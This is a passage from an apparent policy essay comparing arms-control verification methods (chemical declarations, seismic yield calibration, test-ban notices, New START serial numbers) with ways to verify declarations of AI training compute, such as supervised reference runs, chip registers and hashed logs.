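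This rule would be useful for compute. If California required a short declaration starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of its present threshold, a company that wrongly put its total just below 10^26 would still have to file a figure that officials could question. More companies would have to file, but most could send a very short form.

The convention requires a state to declare the coming year's expected activity at least 60 days before the year begins, and any activity added later at least five days before that activity starts. The American reporting proposal of 2024 had no such rule for activity added later.

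Inspectors can make no more than two routine visits a year to a Schedule 2 site. They give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than 96 hours. They check production records against the declaration and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The samples provide some evidence that the declaration is complete, but only for the places inspectors can reach.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in much larger quantities, so the convention accepts ranges instead of the exact figures it requires for chemicals that could be dangerous in small amounts. The text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists has five bands: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. The state must still name the chemical and its purpose. The boundary at 200 tonnes matters most, because the convention allows inspections of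 Schedule 3 sites only above that amount. Inspectors can still show that a range is false, for example if they find records of 40,000 tonnes at a plant that declared 1,000 to 10,000. But the higher bands are much less informative, because a plant could increase production from 11,000 to 99,000 tonnes without changing its entry.

### Figures that make a measurement readable

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to check the other with seismic stations outside its territory. No station could miss an explosion of that size, but working out its yield was harder. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

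M = A + B log q + bias correction

- M is the seismic magnitude that the stations measure.
- q is the yield in kilotons.
- A and B are constants worked out from past explosions of known yield.
- The bias correction allows for differences in the rock under each test site.

The American constants came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the seismic waves. The waves lost less strength under the Soviet sites, so the same explosion looked bigger. The United States had seen this effect with an 80-kiloton explosion it set off in Alaska in 1965, which the Nevada formula put at 300 kilotons.

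The treaty's original protocol was supposed to solve this problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*, each side would declare the boundaries of its test sites and the density, water content and other properties of the rock. It would also give the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. These yields had to be as near the limit as possible and at least a tenth of it. The other side could then use its own recordings of those explosions to correct the formula.

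The exchange did not take place until June 1988 because it depended on ratification, which the United States put off. Meanwhile, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well over the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific panel accepted in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine find that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still appear to exceed the limit, but only by amounts that scatter in the estimates would be expected to produce even if every test had complied.

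Both writers favour a test ban, and they blame the dispute mainly on officials who did not want one. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as the on-site method that President Reagan wanted. That method, CORRTEX, timed the shock wave with a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. In a 1988 demonstration for Soviet scientists in Nevada, it measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Distant Soviet stations measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

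With a "factor of two" uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less and about the same chance of being measured at more than 600, and a state couldn't choose which error it would get. Some American officials also misdescribed this margin of error, treating it as if it let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons.

A developer can often choose the direction of the error in its figures. If it declares a false utilisation or number format, the error always favours the developer. A margin that would be safe for a seismic reading is therefore too generous for figures that come only from the developer.

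Combining independent measurements reduces the error. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, and their errors are unrelated, together they are accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). If each is accurate to within a factor of 2, two methods together are accurate to within a factor of about 1.6, and three to within about 1.5. The same would apply to estimates of training compute from electricity use, chip logs and the model's design, as long as nobody calculated one estimate from another.

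Because nobody can predict a test's yield exactly, the treaty also allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. A compute limit would need a similar allowance for runs that slightly exceed their forecast. A companion treaty applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation, so neither side could evade it by calling a weapon test peaceful.

### A reference run

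A training-run declaration could also include a calibration entry. The developer would let the verifier observe a short part of the run on the declared cluster, with the real model and settings, and measure computation and electricity use together. The verifier could then estimate the computation in the rest of the run from the electricity meter.

Suppose 100,000 H100 chips perform 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a supervised six-hour reference run and use 336 megawatt-hours, which is about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour. If the chips use 121,000 megawatt-hours over the whole 90-day run, the total should be about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Without the reference run, a verifier who knew only the chip count and the dates, and assumed utilisation of 20 to 60%, could only estimate that the total was between 1.5 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

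The nuclear protocol did not require either side to set off an explosion just for calibration, and a developer wouldn't need to train an extra model either, because the six hours could come from the declared run. If that run changed along the way, each chip type, number format and stage of training, including reinforcement learning, would need its own reference, just as each kind of rock needed its own test data.

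A developer could cheat by using slow software while the verifier watched and faster software afterwards. If it performed half as many operations per megawatt-hour during the supervised hours, the verifier would underestimate the operations in the rest of the run by half. The verifier should therefore choose the hours without warning, much as chemical inspectors must keep plants from predicting exactly when they will visit. Nobody has tested this on a large run, and the number of operations per megawatt-hour may drift even when the developer is honest. Kimpson uses a similar idea on a single chip, recording permitted work to help a monitor recognise undeclared training.

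### Voluntary notices

A large mining blast can look like a small nuclear test, so the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, asks states to give notice of any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, in advance if possible. According to *Confidence-Building Measures*, an analysis of the treaty from the Federation of American Scientists, the notice gives the location, time and purpose of the blast, the amount and type of explosive, and its configuration. For blasts made up of many charges with short delays between them, states report each year on the sites and how often they use them. They can also invite officials to visit, or help to arrange explosions that calibrate the monitoring network.

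These notices cover activity that the treaty allows. They are useful because a monitor that can explain a suspicious signal doesn't have to request an inspection. The AI equivalent would be notice of any large computing job that outside monitors could mistake for training, such as a scientific simulation that makes a cluster's power use rise and fall as training does. Developers would have a reason to send such notices, since they might otherwise be inspected.

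The United States wanted these notices to be compulsory, but they remained voluntary because many other states thought the notices might be too burdensome and doubted they would be very useful. Canada wrote a duty to give notice into its law, but the Department of Justice Canada marks that provision as not in force. The treaty itself was still not in force when CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) appeared, 26 years after the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty.

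The Biological Weapons Convention relies even more on goodwill. Its members have agreed to exchange yearly returns covering matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the convention has no inspectorate to check them. Others can at least check a mining notice against seismic records. Voluntary promises to share details of training runs are closer to the biological returns, unless somebody also monitors the data centres.

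### Numbers on missiles

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, relied on a large shared database. The two sides exchanged databases within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the database as listing the numbers, types and locations of everything under the treaty, with inspections to confirm the contents. Defence IQ puts the number of on-site inspections at 18 a year. Notification forms from the US Department of Defense show that a state declaring a prototype missile gave the missile's length, diameter and unique identifier, the name and coordinates of its location, and the date of the change.

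The identifier was a serial number. The earlier START treaty defined it as a production number that never repeats, according to the US Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, and used it for missiles on mobile launchers. New START was cheaper and simpler to verify, yet it extended identifiers to every intercontinental ballistic missile, as the inspection annex hosted by NTI shows. The negotiators evidently thought the identifiers were worth keeping.

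Declaring serial numbers was more useful than declaring only a total. If a state declares only that it has 50 missiles at a base, an inspector who sees one can't tell whether it is among the 50. If the state also declares serial numbers, a missile whose number is not in the database is evidence of a false declaration, even if the inspector sees no others. However, the state applied the numbers itself, so it could have put the same number on two missiles and hoped that nobody would see both.

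Chip serial numbers would work the same way. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing from the register, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This check would not detect chips in a building the inspector didn't know about. For that problem, Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing another part of these treaties, a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring.

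Russia suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States called this a violation but never accused Russia of exceeding the weapons limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said that US intelligence could still judge whether Russia was keeping its promises. The treaty expired in February 2026. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing a replacement (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

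A treaty on training runs would probably work less well without inspectors. Harack and colleagues point out that states can't reliably find out the details of one another's computing on their own. Satellites would still show the data centres, but not what the chips were doing.

### What a training run leaves behind

A missile can sit in the same place for years, so an inspector who comes late can still count it. A training run ends, and the cluster may begin serving customers the same day. Nuclear tests and chemical production are also events rather than objects, but they leave different evidence:

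| Declared activity | What remains afterwards | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a missile | The missile and its serial number | The state that owns it |
| Producing a chemical | The plant, its records and perhaps traces in its equipment | Mostly the company |
| Testing a nuclear weapon underground | Seismic recordings | Any country with suitable stations |
| Training a model | The chips, weights and logs; bills for electricity or rented computing | Mostly the developer; utilities and cloud companies hold the bills |

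The chips and buildings do persist, so the treaty practice of declaring exact sites, owners and serial numbers applies to them almost unchanged. Harack and colleagues similarly favour checks that focus on chips, because physical hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

Calibration would work for training runs only if a meter were recording during the run. Seismic stations around the world were already running when each bomb exploded, so two countries could exchange yields in 1988 and use them to interpret older recordings. No comparable network records what data centres compute. A verifier who first hears of a run after it ends can't measure its power draw, so advance notice matters more for a training run than for a missile.

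Chemical inspectors' practice of checking records needs the most adjustment for AI training runs. A chemical company that falsified its production records might still have to explain the traces in its pipes. Chips keep no trace of a training run once their memory is cleared, and a developer could rewrite its logs. The records are therefore much better evidence if the developer filed hashes of them during the run.

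A hash can also identify a model, but unlike a missile's serial number, it is the same for every exact copy of the weights. An inspector therefore can't use it to count the copies or to show that the developer has destroyed the last one.
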